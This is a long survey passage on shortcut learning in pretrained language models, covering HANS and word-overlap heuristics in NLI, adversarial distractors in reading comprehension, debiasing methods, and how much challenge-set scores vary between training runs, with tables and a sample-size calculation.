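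Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tested the data explanation by removing counterexamples. They ranked MNLI's neutral and contradiction pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, then removed pairs starting with the highest share. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect.

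This is good evidence that BERT's limited success on HANS depends on counterexamples in MNLI, but it doesn't show exactly which ones. 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, and Tu and colleagues found only 727 neutral or contradictory pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. (McCoy and colleagues' figure of 261 presumably comes from stricter word matching.) So pairs in which most of the words match may have helped too.

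In the same study, a network with BERT-base's architecture but random starting weights scored 49.9% on HANS, compared with 62.5% for the pretrained version. Models with more pretraining also score higher, so weak pretraining could well be part of the problem. However, pretrained models lost this advantage when the counterexamples were removed from the training data. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model generalise from a few counterexamples but doesn't enable it to extrapolate to patterns it has never seen in the task.

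If that is right, the easiest heuristic to unlearn should be lexical overlap, which accounts for about 85% of the 727 pairs. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on SNLI and two paraphrase datasets alongside MNLI, its accuracy on HANS rose from 76% to 90% for lexical overlap and from 59% to 62% for constituent cases, but stayed at 53% for subsequence cases. The added data did not help RoBERTa-base, whose overall score went from 74.1% to 72.8%, a change within the variation between runs.

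### Longer training and different code

BERT may also have been fine-tuned too briefly. Fine-tuning usually lasts three or four epochs (passes through the training data) because accuracy on MNLI hardly improves after that. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base for 20 epochs and found that its HANS score kept rising until about the tenth. They also looked at non-entailed MNLI pairs with at least 80% word overlap. The model needed more than 15 epochs to fit the training pairs of this kind, and its accuracy on the held-out ones also levelled off around the tenth epoch.

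Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, report the same effect. Their ordinary BERT-base models, trained for three epochs, averaged 52% on HANS over ten runs and labeled 94.7% of the pairs "entailment". They say in an appendix that training for more than 10 epochs at the same learning rate improves HANS performance significantly, but they give no figures, so Tu and colleagues' curves are better evidence.

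Too little training and too few counterexamples are largely the same explanation. In three epochs, a model processes almost 1.2 million pairs, and only 783 of those are counterexamples (261, each seen three times). More epochs give it more chances to learn from them. Without the counterexamples, more epochs add no such chances, which fits the near-chance scores in the removal experiment.

The number of epochs does not fully explain accuracy on HANS. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned BERT-base with the training code of a popular software library and with their own code. The library's code gave 54% on HANS, averaged over three runs, and their own gave 69% after four epochs, averaged over 16 runs. Accuracy on MNLI was 84% both times. The models had the same architecture and similar learning rates, and Bhargava and colleagues did not establish what caused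 the difference. The 69% is also higher than the 62.5% that Tu and colleagues got with up to 20 epochs.

Two ways of running the ordinary procedure differ by 15 points, so a remedy's HANS score means little to anyone comparing papers unless it comes with a baseline from the same code. For instance, training on the extra datasets raised Tu and colleagues' BERT-base from 62.5% to 68.2%, slightly below what Bhargava and colleagues got with no remedy.

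### Two strategies that worked and three that didn't

Bhargava and colleagues also tried five ways to improve on the ordinary result. Using a larger model was the most reliable, although size made no difference among the four smallest BERTs, which all scored between 50% and 52%.

The other success came from choosing the training data. Bhargava and colleagues recorded how much probability a model gave to the correct label of each MNLI pair during training, and called a pair "hard" if that probability stayed low. They then trained RoBERTa-large on some easy pairs followed by hard ones. With about 25% of the training data, it did well on both MNLI and HANS, but it lost its good performance on HANS when they added another 13%, so it's hard to see how someone without access to HANS would know when to stop. They found no amount of data at which BERT-base did well on both.

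Their three failures all restricted the model in some way, in the hope that it would learn more general rules.

- A Siamese network encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately, so that the words of one can't attend to the words of the other. With BERT-base it scored 51% on HANS and 77% on MNLI.
- Adapters are small trainable layers inserted into a model whose original parameters stay fixed. They gave BERT-large 57% on HANS, compared with 72% for ordinary fine-tuning with the same code.
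- HEX projection tries to remove from BERT's output whatever a simple model can learn from word co-occurrence. It left BERT-base at 51% on HANS and reduced its MNLI score to 56%.

The adapter and HEX results come from single runs, so better settings might have helped more. The Siamese result is perhaps the most informative, because blocking direct comparison between the words of the two sentences lowered accuracy on MNLI and the model still didn't learn a better rule.

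### Could the test be at fault?

Converting three labels to two does not explain BERT's low scores on HANS. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%. The official method counts this as "entailment", whereas adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities would make it "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues tried both methods and found little difference, because the models almost always gave more than half of the probability to one label. They also retrained the models with neutral and contradiction already merged. BERT then scored 4%, 2% and 20% on the non-entailed pairs for the three heuristics, no better on the whole than before.

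The templates are a more serious concern. Thirty templates with 1,000 variants each are closer to 30 questions than to 30,000, and a change from 0% to 100% on one template moves the overall score by 3.3 points. Some of the sentences are also odd. But McCoy and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested BERT on an older dataset of comparisons, in which one sentence might state that a cat is nastier than a dog and the other the reverse. BERT scored 100% on the entailed pairs but only 28% on short non-entailed pairs and 26% on long ones. Its failure therefore can't be dismissed as an artifact of narrow templates, which matter more for interpreting a model's success.

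### What a high score means

A model can get a perfect score on HANS by learning its templates. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on HANS examples, all of them quickly reached 100%. But learning most of the templates doesn't always help with the rest. McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to BERT's training data but left out the passive sentences that don't entail their hypotheses, and BERT scored 0% on those. When they instead left out the passives that do entail their hypotheses, BERT scored 0% on those, presumably because it had learned from the remaining passive template that all passives have the same label.

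A high score means more if the model has seen only ordinary training data. If such a model does well on both labels for all three heuristics, it is not applying any of them to every example, at least in short, simple sentences. An overall score can hide differences between heuristics. RoBERTa-base's 74% in Tu and colleagues' experiments combines 89% on lexical overlap with 64% on subsequences. The 98% that Gupta and colleagues report for a version of DeBERTaV3 is for lexical overlap alone.

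A model that does well on HANS may still rely heavily on repeated words. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) examines smaller networks extracted from a fine-tuned model, only some of which generalise to tests like HANS. The same nine attention heads (units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights) appear in all the networks trained on MNLI, and several of them link words that occur in both sentences. Removing some of these heads from the full model makes it generalise worse. This makes sense, because a model has to match up the words before it can detect that their roles have changed.

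HANS also tests only the high end of word overlap. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) sorts NLI pairs by how much their words overlap and finds the bias towards entailment only when the overlap is complete. Between 80% and just under 100%, BERT and RoBERTa show no notable bias. When the overlap is low, they are biased towards non-entailment. This bias affects a wider range of pairs, and a model could have it and still score 100% on HANS.

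Bhargava and colleagues found another bias that HANS would not detect. They took MNLI pairs on which BERT-base had low confidence and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words, which reduces word overlap. The model's accuracy rose by 18 points on entailed pairs and fell by 29 points on contradictions, whereas a model that relied on overlap should have predicted entailment less often. BERT-base seems to have defaulted to "entailment" when it could not process the corrupted sentences.

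Progress on HANS also does not imply progress on the equivalent shortcut in another task. PAWS is a challenge set for paraphrase identification, with pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. The pretraining that raised scores on HANS did almost nothing on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. After training on QQP, BERT-base scored 36% on them, compared with 41% without pretraining, and RoBERTa-large scored 40%. Tu and colleagues point out that QQP contains only 247 counterexamples of this kind and that PAWS sentences average 21 words, compared with 9 in HANS, so a model probably needs more examples to learn the pattern. Even with almost 12,000 PAWS pairs to train on, their models had difficulty reaching 90%.

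## Distractor sentences and altered options in reading comprehension

Matching words is also a shortcut in reading comprehension. In SQuAD, the sentence that contains the answer usually resembles the question, so a model can do well by finding the most similar sentence and picking out a phrase of the right kind. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested for this by adding a sentence to each passage that resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

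### How AddSent works

One SQuAD passage describes how Nikola Tesla left Gospić for Prague in 1880, and the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" Jia and Liang's procedure, AddSent, first changes the question's meaning by swapping names and numbers for similar ones, and nouns and adjectives for their antonyms. Here, "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and "1880" becomes "1881". It then takes a fake answer, "Chicago", from a fixed list with one entry for each type of answer. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into the statement "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." Five online workers then each correct the grammar, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer.

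AddSent tries each remaining version of the distractor sentence at the end of the passage and scores the model on the one that gives its worst result. A variant, AddOneSent, adds one version at random without querying the model.

Jia and Liang ran AddSent on 1,000 SQuAD questions with 16 published models, all of which predate BERT. The average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models they examined more closely, when the added sentence turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer was a phrase from that sentence 96.6% of the time. Word matching may also have contributed to the successes. For one of the four models, a BiDAF ensemble, the question and the original passage shared four consecutive words in 41.5% of the cases where the model kept its correct answer and 21.0% of the cases where it didn't.

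People's F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because AddSent keeps the worst of up to five attempts and people occasionally make mistakes on any passage. On AddOneSent, they scored 89.2.

### Moving the distractor

Jia and Liang then trained a single BiDAF model on SQuAD plus passages with AddSent distractors, skipping the workers' corrections to save money. Its F1 on AddSent was 70.4, compared with 34.8 for a BiDAF model trained on SQuAD alone, and its score on ordinary SQuAD was 0.7 points lower. They also tested both models on AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the beginning of the passage instead of the end and uses a different list of fake answers. There the retrained model scored 39.2 and the ordinary one 34.3. Jia and Liang suspected that the retrained model had just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the fake answers it had seen in training.

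Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated these two explanations using a stronger model that also predates BERT. They tested it with the distractor moved but the fake answers unchanged. They also tried more varied training data, placing distractors at random positions and drawing fake answers from all of SQuAD's real answers of the same type.

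| Training data | SQuAD | AddSent | Distractor moved to start | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent distractors | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 77.1 |

Moving the distractor lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another five. Training on varied data eliminated both losses.

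This improvement shows that the first retraining failed partly because its examples were too uniform. However, the distractors in these tests are all lightly altered copies of the question. A model could do well on all of the tests by giving less weight to any sentence that repeats most of the question, regardless of where the sentence appears or what answer it contains.

### BERT on the same tests

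BERT raised the scores on AddSent and AddOneSent but remained far more vulnerable than people. *QAInfomax* (Yeh and Chen, 2019) tested BERT-base, and *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT-large. Neither paper reports a score on AddSentMod.

| Reader | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 earlier models (average) | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
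| BERT-base | 88.5 | 51.0 | 63.4 |
| BERT-large | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

On AddSent, BERT-base lost 37.5 points, almost as many as the earlier models' average of 39. It outscored them mainly because it started with a higher score on SQuAD. BERT-large lost 30 points, so its advantage came partly from a smaller drop.

Yang and colleagues trained BERT-large on inputs whose word vectors they had nudged in the direction that most increased the model's error. This added 2.5 points on AddSent, 1.4 on AddOneSent and 1.0 on SQuAD itself. BERT-large made many more errors on AddSent to begin with, so the gain there was smaller in proportion than the gain on SQuAD. The method removed about 12% of the shortfall from a perfect score on SQuAD, 6% on AddSent and 5% on AddOneSent. Yang and colleagues conclude that it made BERT a better reader in general but did little to protect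 it against distractors.

Yeh and Chen got a more targeted gain by training BERT-base to produce answer representations that carry information about the question and the rest of the passage. F1 rose by 3.5 points on AddSent and 1.5 on AddOneSent, and barely changed on SQuAD. But each figure is the best of at least three runs, so gains of this size are hard to interpret.

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) evaluated more than 350 models on 16 datasets. In many cases, a model's in-distribution score alone determined its out-of-distribution score, and training methods meant to improve robustness brought no significant benefit.

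### Learning from scrambled or missing text

In multiple-choice reading comprehension, the model chooses among written options instead of selecting part of the passage. In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-large on five such datasets after shuffling or deleting parts of the training examples. The table gives its accuracy on RACE (English exams for Chinese middle and high schools), MCScript (questions about everyday activities) and DREAM (questions about dialogues).

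| Training input | RACE (middle) | RACE (high) | MCScript | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.6% | 64.7% | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Passage words shuffled | 63.2% | 56.6% | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| No question | 57.7% | 57.8% | 84.5% | 62.2% |
| No passage | 48.1% | 51.5% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Options only | 41.9% | 45.3% | 72.5% | 41.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |

When trained on the options alone, BERT kept about half of its usual advantage over guessing on the high-school exams and 60% on MCScript. Shuffling every passage in MCScript lowered its score by only about one point. Si and colleagues conclude that BERT mainly learns which keywords go with correct answers and doesn't need correct word order to solve the task.

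The second conclusion goes too far. Only the training examples were incomplete or scrambled; the test questions were intact, unlike in the partial-input baselines for NLI. BERT had already learned a lot about word order in pretraining and could still use that knowledge on the test. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning on these datasets doesn't have to teach word order, but it doesn't show that the resulting model ignores word order.

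Better evidence comes from Si and colleagues, who tested BERT models trained on complete examples by appending gibberish to each passage. They made the gibberish by shuffling the words of the question together with those of its wrong options. In one MCScript passage, the narrator wakes at 7:00, and the options are "9:00 am" and "seven o'clock". The added text was "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?" Such additions reduced accuracy from 87.7% to 36.2% on MCScript, well below guessing, and from 64.7% to 34.5% on the high-school exams. BERT evidently favored options whose words appeared in the passage, even in a meaningless order.

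### Altered options on RACE

*Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduces four altered versions of the RACE test. One adapts AddSent by inserting two sentences at random positions in the passage, each containing a different wrong option. For the question "Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to \_", one inserted sentence is "Zimmerman was trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison to build an art centre for children", which ends with a wrong option. Another version swaps adjacent letters in important words. The other two replace the wrong options, one with phrases a model extracts from the passage and the other with text a model generates.

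Annotators correctly answered 90% to 96% of a sample of 50 questions from each altered version. The next table compares BERT-large and RoBERTa-large after ordinary training with RoBERTa-large after adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data.

| Test | BERT, ordinary | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, trained on same alteration | RoBERTa, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
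| Unaltered | 68.5% | 83.7% | – | 81.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 25.5% | 62.3% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Swapped letters | 48.8% | 69.4% | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| Extracted options | 32.9% | 48.8% | 89.4% | 89.9% |
| Generated options | 56.3% | 68.9% | 86.5% | 87.8% |

Adversarial training seems to work too well. The retrained models score higher on three of the altered tests than on the original exam, even though the original should be easier.

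To try to explain the results on the two tests with new options, Si and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on the options alone. It scored 39.8% on the original RACE, 73.8% with extracted options and 83.7% with generated ones, while guessing would give 25%. In both altered tests, an exam writer wrote the correct option and a program supplied the other three, so a model can try to pick out the one a person wrote. For the question about Everett, the correct answer was "provide money for a skateboard park". The extracted options were "build the ramps", "provide" and "repair the fence, it will be a great place for a skateboard park", two of which don't complete the sentence properly.

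This inflates the apparent gain because only the retrained model has seen a program's options in training and could learn to tell them from human-written ones. When RoBERTa's score on extracted options rises from 48.8% to 89.4%, the increase combines any improvement in reading with the ability to recognise a program's work, which would not help on an exam written entirely by people. The options-only score can't be used to separate the two, since a model that also has the passage may not always use the cue. But with generated options, a model given the passage and question as well scored just 2.8 points more than one given only the options.

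The inserted sentences leave the options unchanged, so Si and colleagues needed a different check. They inserted a sentence made from the unaltered question and the *correct* option. In the example, the passage would now state that Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to provide money for a skateboard park. RoBERTa with ordinary training scored 95.8%. It scored 19.7% after training on inserted sentences and 11.3% after training on all four alterations.

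Both retrained models did worse than guessing because they had apparently learned to reject any option that appears in a sentence resembling the question. That rule also explains the 88%, because the inserted sentences contain two of the three wrong options, and a model that rejects both has only two options left. The rule also confirms the worry about Wang and Bansal's varied distractors, at least for RoBERTa on RACE, where the sentences were inserted at random positions and contained many different answers.

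Gains on one alteration mostly did not transfer to the others. Training on swapped letters, for example, lowered RoBERTa's score on the other three altered tests by two to five points. The main exception was training on extracted options, which raised the score on inserted sentences from 62.3% to 76.2%. Si and colleagues suggest that the model came to rely less on matching text. It may instead have learned to reject any option copied word for word from the passage, a rule that works for extracted options and also helps with inserted sentences. Testing this model on the passages that state the correct answer would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report that result.

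### Settings tuned on one cue

Like adversarial training, other remedies can depend on what researchers had in mind when they set them up. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) tested two debiasing methods that use a model relying on a known cue to steer the main model away from that cue. They applied both methods to BERT-base for six cues in SQuAD, but chose the settings using only one, the tendency of answers to appear close to words from the question, which AddSent also exploits. They also tried repeating training examples that go against a cue until these were as common as examples that follow it.

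The table shows the change in F1, averaged over three other question-answering datasets.

| Cue | Repeating examples | Learned-Mixin | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer near question words (used for tuning) | +0.6 | −1.3 | +2.8 |
| Answer length | −2.7 | −8.0 | +2.4 |
| Similarity of question and answer | −0.4 | −5.0 | +2.7 |
| Number of suitable names in passage | +1.0 | −3.6 | +2.3 |
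| Words shared by question and passage | +0.3 | −8.2 | +1.5 |
| Position of the question's subject | −1.5 | −5.8 | +2.2 |

Both debiasing methods did best on the cue used for tuning. Learned-Mixin's results differed greatly between cues, and its settings were clearly poor for several of the others. Confidence regularisation was much less sensitive to the choice of cue. Repeating examples, which has no comparable settings to tune, also did better on the tuning cue than its own average, so some of the pattern may come from the cues themselves. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences mean little.

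A small set of examples from the target domain, if available, can help in choosing which distractors to add to the training data. *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020) describes an automatic search for the best mixture of distractors, guided by such a set, and reports gains of up to 5.0% out of domain.

Mikula and colleagues also measured whether debiasing reduced reliance on the cue. For the first cue, they split SQuAD's validation questions by whether the answer is within seven words of a question word or further away. Their measure of reliance is the gap in accuracy between the two groups, minus an allowance for sampling error. Confidence regularisation increased this gap by 1.1 points, but it also raised F1 by 7.5 points on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions from Google users.

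A likely reason is that the other datasets contain the same cues. RoBERTa-large learned each measured cue from at least one dataset besides SQuAD, and training on TriviaQA made it rely on all of them more than training on SQuAD did. Some of the gap reflects real difficulty, since a distant answer may be harder to find, but for most cues the gap was larger for the models than for SQuAD's human annotators.

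## One hundred copies of BERT: how much results vary between training runs

Several of the gains reported so far come from a single run or from the best of a few. To measure how much runs differ, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. On MNLI's matched development set, the held-out examples with public labels, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", they scored between 0.0% and 66.2%.

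All the models started from the same pretrained BERT and trained for three epochs with Google's code. They differed only in their random seed.

On MNLI, the models also mostly agreed on individual examples. On average, a pair of models gave the same label to 93.1% of examples. Of the 9,815 development examples, 6,526 were labeled correctly by all 100 models and 526 were labeled incorrectly by all 100, though some of those 526 have questionable reference labels.

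The models also scored similarly on the half of HANS where the premise entails the hypothesis, with none below 93% for any of the three heuristics. Their scores differed on the non-entailed half.

| Non-entailed HANS pairs | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all five templates | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| Lexical overlap: subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
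| Lexical overlap: prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Lexical overlap: relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Lexical overlap: two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Lexical overlap: passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Subsequence, all five templates | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Constituent, all five templates | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

The BERT model in the original HANS paper scored 16% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, one standard deviation below the average of the 100 models. It did better on the pairs with "unless", scoring 50%, but that was also the result of a single model, and the 100 models scored between 14% and 70% on that template.

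Most of this variation does not show up in the overall HANS score, which is an average of six categories. Five of them are fairly steady, so a standard deviation of 12 points in the sixth adds only about two points to the standard deviation of the overall score. Models that do better on the non-entailed pairs for a heuristic also tend to do worse on the entailed ones, which cancels some of the difference between models.

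### Other tests and other models

Zhou and colleagues used more test sets but fewer training runs. They fine-tuned eight models ten times each on SNLI and MNLI combined, then tested them on 15 datasets. Six of the models were the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained transformer. The other two were versions of ESIM, an older model.

Small tests give noisier scores than large ones, so the researchers multiplied each standard deviation by the square root of the number of examples, then divided the result by the same figure for MNLI. For BERT-base, this ratio was 11 on HANS and 14 on a stress test of numerical reasoning, but about 1 on the hard SNLI examples that Gururangan and colleagues selected. The highest ratio was 27, for RoBERTa-large on numerical reasoning, where its accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 0.2 on MNLI.

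Results can vary little between runs because every run does poorly. ESIM's scores on HANS had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, with every run at about 50%.

Scores on these tests also fluctuated within a run. Zhou and colleagues saved a version of each model, called a checkpoint, every 500 training steps. Accuracy on numerical reasoning could change sharply from one checkpoint to the next, while accuracy on MNLI rose smoothly. Across the checkpoints of a run, the rank correlation between scores on SNLI and either half of MNLI was above 0.95. Correlations between these standard tests and the challenge sets were much lower, especially for numerical reasoning and the word-overlap stress test. Researchers usually keep the checkpoint that scores best on the standard test, so for some challenge sets their choice is close to random.

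Choosing checkpoints by their scores on the challenge set itself doesn't solve the problem of varying results. Zhou and colleagues picked BERT-base checkpoints using 80% of each challenge set and tested them on the remaining 20%. On numerical reasoning, average accuracy rose from 41% to 48%, but the standard deviation fell only from 3.5 to 2.6 points. On the word overlap test, average accuracy rose from 60% to 66%, but the standard deviation tripled from 0.9 to 2.7 points.

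### Why a large test can be so noisy

HANS has 30,000 pairs, so one might expect chance differences between runs to average out. They don't, because the runs' errors are correlated.

Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run answers example $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The run's accuracy on $n$ examples is $A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i C_i$. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of terms, including each term with itself, and the covariance of a term with itself is its variance. This gives the decomposition that Zhou and colleagues use:

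$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)\right]$$

The first sum measures how much the answer to each example varies between runs. The second measures how much answers to different examples vary together, and is positive if runs that get one example right tend to get others right too.

Suppose a test has 1,000 examples and the model answers each one correctly in half of the runs. Each $C_i$ then has a variance of 0.25, so the first sum is 250. If the answers are independent, the second sum is zero, the variance of the accuracy is 250/1,000,000, and the standard deviation is 1.6 points.

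Now suppose every pair of examples has a correlation of 0.1, which makes each covariance 0.025. The 499,500 pairs, each counted twice, contribute 24,975, about a hundred times as much as the individual variances. The standard deviation rises to 15.9 points. Adding more examples of the same kind barely reduces it. With 30,000 examples, it would be 15.8 points, compared with 0.3 if the answers were independent.

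Zhou and colleagues estimated that, for BERT-base, the variances of individual examples account for a little over half of the total variance on MNLI, but less than 1% on HANS and on numerical reasoning. The figures from the 100 BERTs fit this. If the 1,000 swapped pairs were equally hard and varied independently, a mean accuracy of 19% would have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The actual standard deviation of 17 points implies an average correlation of roughly 0.19 between examples.

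Templates produce such correlations because their examples differ almost only in their nouns and verbs. A model that has learned to identify the subject can handle "The doctor visited the lawyer" and hundreds of sentences like it, while a model that relies only on shared words gets all of them wrong. Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations and found blocks of strongly correlated examples in HANS, with edges that matched the templates, but no such blocks in MNLI.

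They also report the pair of HANS examples with the highest covariance, but this is weaker evidence. Its covariance of 0.278 is the highest possible for ten runs with the usual small-sample correction, and it means five runs got both examples right and five got both wrong. Among 30,000 examples, many pairs would match this well by chance.

A comparison of two kinds of numerical test supports the explanation too. For BERT-base, the normalised deviation is 1.0 on inference problems taken from news and other real sources, and 13.2 on artificial ones. (Most of the artificial problems are the numerical stress test again, so this is not a separate confirmation of that result.)

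Shared templates amplify the variance between runs only where the runs disagree. The passive pairs in HANS are as similar to each other as the swapped pairs are, but nearly every model gets nearly all the passive pairs wrong, so there is little variance to amplify.

### Two regions of the loss surface

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues looked for what distinguishes the 100 models. Each model is a point in a space with 110 million dimensions, one per parameter. Each point has a loss, which measures how badly a model with those parameters does on MNLI, and training moves a model towards points with low loss.

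To compare two trained models, the researchers mixed their parameters in varying proportions, $\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B$, and measured the loss of each mixture on 512 MNLI examples. Two models lie in the same basin if the loss stays low all the way from $\theta_B$ to $\theta_A$, and a rise in between is a barrier. For each pair, the researchers used the height of the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them as a distance, then sorted the models into two clusters using these distances.

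| | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation of the HANS score | 11.0 | 3.3 |

The 20-point difference is striking because the clustering used no HANS data. Models in the smaller cluster behave as though the premise were an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger cluster are more sensitive to syntax but tend to do worse on the constituent pairs, apparently because a model has to recognise clauses before it can adopt the constituent heuristic.

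Based on the figures in the table, the difference between the clusters accounts for only about 29% of the variance in the lexical overlap scores. The rest is variation within the clusters, mostly within the larger one. A model's position relative to the two clusters predicts its score better, with a correlation of at least 0.65.

More training doesn't reliably move a model out of the worse cluster. Juneja and colleagues tracked 100 models fine-tuned on QQP, and these models also formed two clusters. With more training, models near the boundary sometimes drifted to the larger cluster, while those near the centre of the smaller one became more entrenched. The QQP clusters differed by only 1.2 points of F1 on PAWS, so which cluster a model ended up in mattered much less than it did on MNLI.

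Training only the added layer first, and then the whole network, mostly eliminated the clusters on MNLI. It changed the HANS scores only slightly, which is another sign that the basins do not fully explain the variation in HANS scores.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. When these models behave differently on other data, nothing in the procedure makes it more likely to produce the ones that people would want.

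They contrast underspecification with a conflict between the training data and the intended use. In one example, a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink markings that surgeons draw around suspicious ones. The ink helps predict the diagnosis in such data, so the most accurate model has to use it, and every run should end up with the same defect. When the problem is underspecification, a model without the defect would score just as well, and whether a run produces such a model is partly luck.

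The 100 BERTs show both patterns. Their results vary widely on swapped subjects and objects, as underspecification predicts. All the runs fail on passives, so the cause must be something they share, which could be the data or the pretrained network they all started from.

McCoy, Min and Linzen suspected that repeating the pretraining would make the results vary even more. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with five copies of BERT-large that differed only in their pretraining seed. They fine-tuned each copy on MNLI 20 times, and all 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched test. Scores varied far more on most stress tests, where models from the same pretrained copy tended to perform similarly.

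The paper reports an F statistic for each test, which compares the variance between the five copies with the variance within them. These statistics imply that the pretraining seed accounts for about 16% of the variance on HANS and 55% on one of the spelling-error tests, though both estimates are rough because there are only five copies. On HANS, at least, most of the variation seems to come from fine-tuning.

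Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found the reverse in a small artificial world. They pretrained 278 transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to work out angles between cities, using problems set entirely in the Americas or entirely outside them, and tested it on problems that mixed the two. Accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band. When they fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, the seed made little difference except for models of middling ability.

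They also have evidence about the cause. They trained a poor model to reproduce a good model's internal vectors, and its accuracy on mixed problems rose to about 28%. Training it to reproduce the good model's outputs instead left its accuracy at 7%. This evidence is clearer than any available for BERT, but a map of cities is much simpler to represent than English syntax, so the result may not carry over to HANS.

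### How many runs a comparison needs

A researcher who compares one run with a remedy to one run without it may see a gain even if the remedy has no effect. Bhargava and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 4 points on HANS as a whole over 16 runs of BERT-base. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or 5.7 points, so a remedy with no effect would appear to gain at least 5 points 19% of the time. On the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, where the standard deviation is 12 points, this would happen 38% of the time.

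Reporting the best run makes this worse. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which on HANS as a whole would look like a gain of 4.7 points over the average of ordinary fine-tuning.

With $k$ runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$. This requires

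$$k \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The next table applies the formula to a real gain of 5 points, assuming that the remedy leaves the spread unchanged.

| Test and model | Standard deviation | Runs needed with and without the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| HANS overall, BERT-base (Zhou and colleagues) | 1.5 | 2 each |
| HANS overall, BERT-base (Bhargava and colleagues) | 4 | 11 each |
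| Numerical reasoning, RoBERTa-large (Zhou and colleagues) | 5.3 | 18 each |
| Non-entailed lexical overlap, BERT-base (McCoy, Min and Linzen) | 12 | 91 each |
| Swapped subject and object, BERT-base (McCoy, Min and Linzen) | 17 | 182 each |

The smallest numbers are slightly too low, because the formula assumes a known spread and a researcher with two runs can barely estimate it. The first two rows also show that the spread can't simply be copied from another paper. Both are for BERT-base on the same test, but the training data and code were different.

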